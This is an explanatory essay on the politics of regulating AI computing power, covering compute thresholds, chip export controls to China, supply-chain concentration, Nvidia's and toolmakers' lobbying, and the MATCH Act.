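# Industry lobbying and the politics of regulating AI computing power

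## What are compute rules, and who gains or loses from them?

In AI policy, compute means the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, and the chips and data centres that supply it. A compute rule is any law or regulation that acts on compute, such as a limit on where chips may go or a legal duty that begins once a training run passes a certain size. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, and California and New York have written their own thresholds. Companies have fought over nearly all of these rules, seldom on the same side, because a rule that blocks a chipmaker's foreign sales can leave more chips for an American cloud provider.

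Governments reach for compute because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to hold on to. Data, algorithms and finished models are files, and anyone with a copy can make another. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons why chips are different. Large clusters need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide. A seller can refuse to hand over a physical object. Regulators can count chips and measure what they do. And a handful of companies dominate several steps of production. (OpenAI employed several of the authors, Sastry among them, and the group disagreed about which compute rules would be desirable.)

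### From a chip design to a trained model

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but don't own the factories that make them. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. The foundry depends on toolmakers, above all ASML in the Netherlands, whose extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines project the finest patterns. Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply stacks of fast memory, and a packaging plant joins these to the processor. Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn then mount the chips in racks with networking and cooling.

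Most of the racks go to cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest. Their biggest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Google designs chips, rents them out and trains its own models on them, so a single rule can help one part of the company and hurt another.

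### The main kinds of rule

Export controls require a government licence to send a product abroad, or forbid sending it at all. US controls cover weapons, nuclear materials and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). AI chips are dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Because the rules control shipments, a Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any, a gap that lobbyists on all sides know well.

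Tracking rules cover what happens to chips after they are sold. They might require a registry of who owns which chips, or location verification, which is a technical check that a chip is in or near the country where it is supposed to be. Customer reporting rules apply to cloud providers. Under a know-your-customer duty, a provider has to establish who is renting its machines and keep that information or pass it to the government.

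The remaining types of rule apply to the training of models. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on legal duties, such as safety tests or incident reports. A training licence would go further by requiring the developer to get permission before training. The United States has export licences, which permit shipments, but no training licences. A cap forbids training above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of threshold in proposed international agreements: activity above a "regulated" threshold needs a licence or monitoring, and activity above a "strict" one is prohibited. Only four of the eight proposals it surveys give numbers, and their strict limits on training range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, a thousandfold difference.

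### How to count training compute

The FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, is the unit for measuring the size of a training run. It is easy to confuse with FLOPS or FLOP/s, which means operations per second and measures how fast a chip or cluster works.

Developers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training algorithm works out how to correct it. That makes six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

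$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

(Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and then only that fraction goes into the sum.)

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, the example would take 20,000 A100s between nine and ten weeks. It would take longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for one another.

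The result falls between the two best-known legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold for its reporting duty at $10^{26}$ FLOP. The developer in the example therefore has duties under the EU Act but would have had none under the order's training threshold. With the same 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the US one at about 1.1 trillion. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest training runs take about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the two thresholds.

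It also matters which computation a rule counts. A recital of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Heim and Koessler favored counting only the main training run, arguing that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total. That was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning after the main run, so leaving it out would now exempt a good deal of work.

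Lobbyists can also cite two other weaknesses of compute thresholds. Most commercial developers do not publish their training compute, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that the available figures for their models are outsiders' estimates. The same paper calls FLOP thresholds futile because better methods let a smaller training run match a larger one. Heim and Koessler accepted much of this. They called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and wanted thresholds used only as a first filter, to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours letting regulators revise it quickly, as the Commission can under the AI Act. Revisions give companies that opposed the original threshold another chance to lobby for a different one.

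### Three theories of who gets the rules they want

Political economists studied why some industries get their way long before anyone regulated chips. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. If a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who contributed nothing, so each member of a large group does better to let the others contribute. Small groups avoid this problem when one or two members gain enough to fund the lobbying themselves. Olson thought this explained the power of business lobbies, because most industries contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A very large firm with an interest unique to itself is a "group of one" and does not have this problem.

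Nvidia comes close to that description on chip sales to China. Hundreds of millions of people might be safer if fewer chips went there, but hardly any of them will contact a senator about it. But Olson thought an industry was strong only on questions that nobody else follows, and much weaker once a question divides the whole country and other large organisations join in. He would therefore expect chipmakers to do well while export policy stays technical, and to lose ground if it becomes a national dispute. The theory is less helpful for explaining think tanks and safety groups that live on donations, since Olson himself thought it not particularly useful for studying philanthropic organisations.

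Olson had asked which groups organise. In the 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler considered what organised industries want from the state, and argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Industries ask for cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complements, and help in fixing prices. Stigler thought barriers usually served an industry better than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms to share it.

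The article's best example is the weight limits that American states set on lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on lorries that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on those that served two or more and so competed with trains. A threshold in FLOP, like a weight limit in pounds, can favour some companies while looking like a purely technical rule. Stigler's theory predicts that established AI developers will support licences that newcomers struggle to get, and that companies which buy chips will have little objection to export controls that keep those chips from foreign rivals.

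The evidence for Stigler's theory is mixed. His statistics on lorry weights came out as expected, but his tests on occupational licensing were weak, as he acknowledged. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's faults. Sam Peltzman, another economist in this tradition, offered a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. In this version, a safety rule may do good on balance and still favour large firms, because they can handle the paperwork. Drug approval is the standard example. The argument fits training licences better than compute thresholds, which exempt small developers by design, at least until cheaper computing brings them over the threshold.

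In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 essay, Bruce Yandle recalled reviewing costly regulations while working in government and finding, to some surprise, that the industries concerned did not always want them gone. The title comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because they sell illegal drink when the legal shops are shut. The two groups need never meet. The Baptists give the law a public justification, and regulators are content with it because it is simple to administer. Yandle thought officials generally prefer simple, uniform rules because these leave fewer decisions to get wrong. A compute threshold is a very simple rule of this kind, since it is a single number of FLOP.

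Yandle's idea predicts that compute rules will pass when people worried about China or about dangerous AI find a company that would profit from the same rules. National security hawks and American buyers of scarce chips are an obvious pair. Opponents can form a similar alliance between believers in free trade and a chipmaker with stock to sell. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* noted that scholars had applied the theory to subjects from antitrust to the North American trade agreement. This flexibility is also the theory's weakness, because it is easy to find a bootlegger behind a law after it has passed, and finding one does not prove that the law depended on one.

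The table applies this reasoning to each kind of company. It shows interests inferred from how the companies earn their money. Their public positions can differ from these interests.

| Rule | Chipmakers | Cloud providers | Frontier developers | Smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Lose foreign sales | Gain supply at home; may lose sites abroad | Gain supply; foreign rivals slow down | Gain if chips get cheaper |
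| Tracking | Pay for the feature; may keep markets that a ban would close | Some checks on their own sites | Fewer smuggled chips for rivals | Little effect |
| Customer reporting | Little direct effect | Pay for checks; may lose clients to foreign clouds | Give up some secrecy | Give up some secrecy |
| Compute threshold | Little effect unless demand slows | Little effect unless they train models | Bear the duties | Exempt below the line |
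| Training licence | Lose if fewer runs go ahead | Lose if fewer runs go ahead | Bear delay; gain shelter from newcomers | May find the door shut |
| Cap | Lose their largest orders | Lose their largest tenants | Cannot scale up; rivals cannot either | Gain on the leaders |

### Where lobbying enters

Most US limits on chip exports have come from BIS rather than directly from Congress. BIS (2020) traces its main powers to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Federal agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, take comments on it and defend the result in court. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls under that act from these requirements, with narrow exceptions. BIS often asks for comments anyway, but it is not required to. Companies also have few grounds to sue over a rule, which makes access to officials more valuable. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog"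 lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, from December 2026, cites sources who said that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, spoke several times a day with officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Teter also helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body of the kind Olson described.

Congress can overrule BIS by passing a law, and a bill on export controls normally starts in the Senate Banking Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The chair largely decides whether it gets a vote, so winning over the chair can stall a bill that most members support, or help a bill advance. On 3 December 2026 the Banking chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico.

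Scott's committee wants those bills inside the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so members add measures that would struggle to pass alone. The Export Control Reform Act became law as part of the NDAA for 2019. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got a chip export bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version for 2027, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Negotiators from the two chambers still have to agree on a single text, largely in private, and they can drop a provision without a recorded vote against it.

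The president can veto the defence bill, but that would also block its military spending. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump wants that spending and would have to sign almost anything attached to it. Trump did veto the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that at least a couple of the chip measures had as much as a 65% chance of passing, with concessions to the White House.

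A president has quicker tools than the veto. Biden created the $10^{26}$ reporting duty by executive order, without a vote in Congress, and Trump revoked it the same way on the first day of his second term. The president can also tell the Commerce Department to grant or refuse export licences, so a company's chief executive who persuades the president may not need to persuade anyone else.

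## Why does the concentration of chipmaking create both a point of control and a strong lobby?

About ten companies control the supply of advanced AI chips, and their chief executives can usually get meetings in Washington. The small number of companies also makes compute rules workable, because officials have few sellers to watch. Governments therefore depend on the firms that have the most money at stake and can organise most easily.

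### Where the supply chain narrows

The shares below are approximate figures for 2025. They leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

| Stage | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips on the open market | Nvidia, AMD | Nvidia over 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix over half; the three together nearly all |
| Contract manufacturing | TSMC, Samsung | TSMC about 70%, and about 90% of the most advanced chips |
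| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% |
| Immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, Nikon | ASML over 90% |
| Etching, deposition and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | No overall leader; KLA over half of inspection |

The Netherlands has never let ASML sell extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese factories use the previous generation, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, and expose each wafer several times to get finer patterns. A factory needs tools from most of the firms in the last row of the table, because each has its own speciality.

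China is a major customer for all of them. NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* (2026) cites a House panel's finding that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion on tools in 2024, or 39% of the main suppliers' revenue. That implies combined revenue of about $97 billion for five companies, ASML and the four in the last row.

If BIS wants to keep a certain machine out of China, it can instruct the one or two companies that sell it instead of finding every Chinese factory that might want one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the House committee's version of a bill on chipmaking tools, would have BIS write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain the new rules and the penalties. Running a policy by letter would be impractical in an industry with 5,000 firms.

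Customers also depend on toolmakers after the sale. DUV machines need constant servicing from the engineers who build them, according to FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. It claims that ending this service could make Huawei's existing DUV machines obsolete within a few years. FDD Action was campaigning for the bill, so its timetable is probably optimistic, but few chip factories could run for long without calibration, software updates and repairs.

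Sellers have much less control over chips after the sale. An Nvidia processor doesn't need a visiting engineer, and it can pass through several resellers after it leaves the company. The small number of chipmakers helps BIS control the first sale of a chip but does little to help it control later resales.

Because there are so few firms, they have little trouble organising, as Olson would have expected. They also agree easily on seeking government money. SEMI, a trade association for toolmakers and their suppliers, published a letter asking Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories beyond 2026. Its 23 signatories included Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML, Tokyo Electron, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which are most of the firms in the table above. Export controls are harder to agree on, because a rule that hurts one company may send its customers to another.

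### What chip companies spend on lobbying

In its mandatory quarterly filings, Nvidia reported spending about $3.5 million on lobbying the US government in the first three quarters of 2025. It spent nearly $5 million over the whole year, and its lobbying staff has grown from 4 in 2022 to 34, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), which follows reporting by CBS.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) is the main trade body for American chip companies, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Micron. It spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, including $250,000 for outside firms. That was its highest annual total, but much less than Nvidia alone spent.

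Nvidia's Tim Teter, a longtime SIA board member, helped run a lobbying effort to preserve the industry's sales to China. CBS News put its cost at nearly $10.5 million. SIA has never spent more than $1.8 million on lobbying in a year, and adding everything Nvidia spent in 2025, including on other subjects, brings the total to less than $6.8 million. The $10.5 million must therefore cover more than one year, more than these two organisations, or both. At their 2025 pace, SIA and Nvidia together would take about 18 months to spend that much.

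Former SIA officials resented Teter's role. Turner recounts that one said Teter had co-opted the association to fight stricter controls on sales to China, and that another described an "aggressive attack dog" who came to dominate it. These former officials may have their own grievances, but their accounts suggest that a trade association was useful even to a "group of one" because it let Nvidia speak for an industry as well as for itself.

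The stakes are easy to estimate. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia gave its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, as $17.1 billion. Lobbying at the 2025 rate of $5 million costs about 29 cents for every $1,000 of that revenue. Suppose that half of the revenue is profit, which is roughly in line with Nvidia's margins, and that the company would otherwise lose all of it for a year. The lobbying pays for itself if it raises the chance of keeping the business by

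$$\frac{\$5\ \text{million}}{0.5 \times \$17.1\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.0006$$

or about one chance in 1,700. Nvidia would be foolish not to lobby at that price, even if it thought lobbying hardly ever worked.

For the same reason, the ratio is poor evidence of influence. It explains why a company would pay for lobbying but doesn't show what the spending achieved. Spending also tends to rise when a company is in trouble, so high spending may reflect a hostile Congress. And larger spenders sometimes lose. Amazon and Microsoft both spend more on lobbying than Nvidia does, and both supported a 2025 proposal to give American buyers first claim on AI chips. Lawmakers left it out of that year's defence bill, as TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported. Nvidia had opposed the proposal, but so had the White House, where David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was arguing that selling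 more chips to China would strengthen American technological leadership. Nvidia's lobbying may have persuaded the White House, or officials may already have wanted what Nvidia was asking for.

### What the filings leave out

A lobbying report lists the bills and agencies that an organisation lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each. The law generally counts an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the person's time for a client, so a chief executive rarely qualifies. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, went to the Capitol on 3 December 2025, during the last days of the fight over the defence bill. He told reporters outside the House speaker's office that he had come to "answer questions about AI", according to TTNews. Such a visit costs little and may influence lawmakers more than a year of work by junior lobbyists.

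Teter described an even closer relationship under oath on 2 December 2026. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) recounts from the transcript that a senior Commerce Department official had asked Teter to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced American chips. Teter sent a draft to prospective Chinese buyers and worked their edits into a proposal for Washington. Lobbying law exempts written information that an official has specifically requested, so some of this work may never have had to be reported. Writing the first draft of a rule is also far more useful to a company than a meeting, because it determines what everyone else will argue about.

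Nvidia has also made promises and gifts that don't count towards its lobbying total. In April 2025 it announced plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States with its partners, and it later gave money towards Trump's White House ballroom. It is hard to tell how much politics influenced the factory pledge, because Nvidia also had commercial reasons to spread its production beyond Taiwan.

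### Toolmakers and the MATCH Act

The makers of chipmaking equipment have as much to lose in China as Nvidia, but their politics are more complicated. The three big American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, together had $19 billion in revenue from China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. ASML got about 30% of its revenue from China that year and expected about 20% in 2026.

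In October 2025 the House panel on China accused all five large toolmakers of having "fueled semiconductor manufacturing in China" by selling to state-owned and military-linked firms (Pietsch, 2025, *Applied Materials, ASML Fueled China Chip-making, Lawmakers Say*). The American companies, in turn, complained about US rules that stop them from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. A Chinese factory that loses its American supplier can turn to a Japanese or Dutch one, so the rule takes a customer from the American company without slowing the factory much.

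Congress took up the complaint in April 2026, when Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, with sponsors from both parties. The bill sets a deadline for allied countries that make key tools, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to match US controls. If they don't, the Commerce Department must extend its own controls to their companies' products.

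The United States claims this power over foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. ASML's machines depend on such technology, and the company makes light sources for them in San Diego. In theory, as ChinaTalk explains, Washington could fine a company that defied the rule, seize its assets or cut it off from American parts.

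The first draft went well beyond matching by also imposing new limits on all five toolmakers, and one expert called it a "runaway train", according to Freifeld of Reuters. Baumgartner had a milder version ready within two weeks.

| | Introduced, 2 April | House committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licence applications to export tools | Denial | Presumption of denial |
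| Servicing in covered factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, without a policy of denial |
| DUV immersion machines | Barred throughout China | Still barred, with exceptions |
| Cryogenic etching tools | Barred throughout China | Countrywide ban dropped |

(Under a presumption of denial, an applicant has to give BIS a strong reason to say yes. Both versions exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own, which protects the plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC there.)

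The last two rows show the most revealing change. The countrywide ban no longer covers cryogenic etching tools, which Lam and Tokyo Electron make to carve deep holes in memory chips at very low temperatures, but it still covers ASML's DUV machines. National security may justify the difference, because China can replace an etching tool more easily than a lithography machine, but the result also suited the American industry. The substitute also forbids the Commerce Department from extending the deadline in a way that would harm "the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to allied competitors.

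American toolmakers want their rivals to face the same limits they do. Senator Pete Ricketts, the MATCH Act's lead Senate sponsor, made their case when he introduced the bill, complaining that current rules put American companies last. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* includes the remark, which shows that the argument crosses party lines. In Yandle's terms, the security hawks are the Baptists, and Lam and Applied Materials are possible bootleggers.

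Lam and Applied Materials would be nervous about backing limits on ASML, though. Etching, deposition and lithography tools work together, so a Chinese factory that can't buy a DUV machine from ASML will also order fewer machines from the American companies. They lose nothing when ASML has to leave a factory that US rules already bar them from supplying. But a countrywide ban would also cover factories that make older kinds of chips, and American companies may still supply those factories. Their ideal law would therefore extend existing US limits to foreign companies and add no new ones. Micron's interest is simpler, because it competes with the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC and would gain if they couldn't get the tools to expand.

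ASML would gain nothing from equal treatment because it is already treated more favorably. The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan expects a smaller loss of about 10% of ASML's forecast revenue for 2028, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026).

Unlike Lam, ASML also has a national government willing to treat its sales as a matter of sovereignty. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Dutch government said in November 2026 that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, and members of the Dutch parliament backed the government. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, objected that allies should settle export controls by consulting each other. ASML has this support because it is important to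 the Dutch economy, but Dutch ministers can't vote on the bill in Congress.

ASML mainly argues that a ban would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese tools, as 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reported. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, expects the opposite. He argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China cannot make its own chips without these machines, and probably won't be able to "for years to come".

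Both could be right, since a ban can hold back Chinese chipmakers now while giving Chinese toolmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. The bill's drafters seem to have seen this danger, since the bill would treat Chinese toolmakers as restricted facilities, to deny them foreign parts, and would expire after five years. But Beijing has been paying for domestic tools for many years, so it is hard to say how much another ban would add to its efforts. ASML also has an obvious commercial reason to prefer the forecast in which it keeps selling.

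The House committee approved the substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50 (2026). In July senators included a version of the bill in a package of changes to the defence bill, despite tech industry opposition that *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) described as significant. 葉 reported on 5 December that when the EU protested, the White House replied that this was Congress's initiative. Three days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill might have to wait until next year. If this Congress ends without passing it, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, and the toolmakers will have another chance to change the text.

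## How did chipmakers win and then lose ground with the White House over sales to China?

Nvidia lost most of its arguments with the Biden administration and won most of them with Trump between May and December 2025. A year later it had permission to sell a powerful chip to China but was selling very few of them, and both parties in Congress were investigating it.

### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

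The controls of October 2022 set two limits, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both. One was a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. The other was a processing score of 4,800. BIS later named this score total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

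$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992$$

Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with a slower link. It made the same change to the newer H100 and called the result the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | On sale until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | On sale until October 2023 |
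| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | On sale until April 2025; licences promised from July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licences available since January 2026 |

Jensen Huang said openly in a 2023 interview that Nvidia had to comply with the rules and had redesigned its products to keep selling legally, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Huang says export compliance comes first in China sales* (2026) recounts. The slower link hampered training, because chips in a large cluster exchange data constantly, but good engineers could work around it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

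In July 2023, as BIS prepared a second round of export controls, the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly asked the administration to hold off, and the chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington to argue against the new rules. BIS went ahead in October. It removed the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls, and extended licensing to many chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 or more. Nvidia then produced the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was less than a sixth of the H100's. The H20 had faster memory than the H100, however, which made it good at running trained models, because a chip that generates text has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory.

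Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit, she would control it "the very next day". When she left office in January 2025, Nvidia's H20 chip was still on sale. Although the industry had twice failed to stop the controls, Nvidia's engineers had recovered much of the market each time by redesigning its chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

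A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Everyone else, including Singapore, Malaysia, India and the Gulf states, got a national quota, by default about 50,000 advanced chips over three years. Cloud providers could build beyond the quotas if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

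Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and praised Trump's first term in the same statement. Oracle, which was building data centres in Malaysia, also attacked it. Microsoft wanted looser treatment for the middle group but accepted the security standards. Anthropic supported the rule and cited smuggling as a reason to tighten it. Nvidia replied that American firms should compete rather than tell "tall tales" about chips hidden in fake baby bumps or packed with live lobsters.

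On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, as were Huang and other executives, and Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of its newest chips to a Saudi state company. The decision was the industry's clearest win, and an easy one, because the rule was Biden's, many friendly governments disliked it, and both chipmakers and the largest cloud providers wanted changes.

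BIS did not replace it with another quota. Eighteen months later the agency partly reversed course by adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

### From the H20 ban to the H200 licence

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which at the time amounted to a ban. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Huang had attended a dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago only days earlier, but this did not prevent the restriction. Senator Chris Van Hollen later raised the dinner at a hearing, citing a reported price of $1 million a plate. According to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Huang answered that he was in Florida to receive an award, that Trump had invited him and that he had not paid.

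Huang met Trump again in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets and argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

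The arrangement raised very little money. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, 15% of which is $7.5 million. The arrangement was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

The H200 was a much bigger concession, since it has nearly seven times the TPP of an H20. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) places the decision after his October summit with Xi Jinping. A BIS rule in January 2026 then allowed case-by-case licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United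 States, show that American customers would not face shortages, and keep shipments to China below half of their US sales. Because the chips enter the United States for testing, the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff, which is probably why it required testing there.

Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, but very few arrived. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) cites Nvidia's figures for the quarter to July 2026, when H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $1 billion. Chinese restrictions stopped Nvidia from selling everything its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge. Its forecast for the current quarter assumes no data-centre chip revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's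 *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Nvidia's argument

Huang defends selling to China by arguing that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from Huawei, that foreign sales pay for American research, and that the United States is better off if the world builds its AI on American technology.

Huang's most important premise was that restrictions would give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. He made this argument in prepared remarks to two House committees on 1 December 2026. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he warned, referring to the mobile networks that Huawei built around the world. Two days later he told senators that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to "practically zero".

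Whether a sale by Nvidia displaces a sale by Huawei depends on what limits Huawei. Suppose Nvidia sells China an amount of compute $N$, and each unit of it reduces Huawei's sales by $s$ units. China's total compute then rises by

$$N \times (1 - s)$$

If Huawei's factories are idle for lack of orders, $s$ is close to 1 and a ban does little except enrich Huawei. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, $s$ is close to 0 and nearly every Nvidia chip is a net gain for China.

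In 2025 the evidence pointed towards a low $s$. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. According to Huawei's own roadmap, its main chip for 2026 would have about half the H200's speed on 8-bit numbers. Huawei has had time since 2025 to beat these figures, and Kessler and McGuire both had reasons to want controls to look effective. But Huawei could supply China by itself only if it had beaten them many times over. The suspected smuggling and the rented data centres in Malaysia also suggest a shortage, since few companies would pay middlemen for Nvidia chips if Huawei could deliver enough good ones.

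Huang has a better case over a longer period. Huawei can use money from captive customers to hire engineers and improve its software, and a company that has moved its code to Huawei's chips may not move back. But American licences can't prevent this if Beijing is determined to protect Huawei. The United States has permitted H200 sales since January, and Nvidia's share is still practically zero. Huang could fairly reply that Beijing learned from the H20 ban not to rely on American suppliers, and he may be right, but lifting more controls now would not undo that April 2025 decision.

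The 5G comparison is also weaker than it sounds. Huawei won those contracts because it could make good equipment cheaply and in volume when no large American company made complete mobile networks. The American supplier leads in AI chips, and the Chinese one has struggled to fill orders at home.

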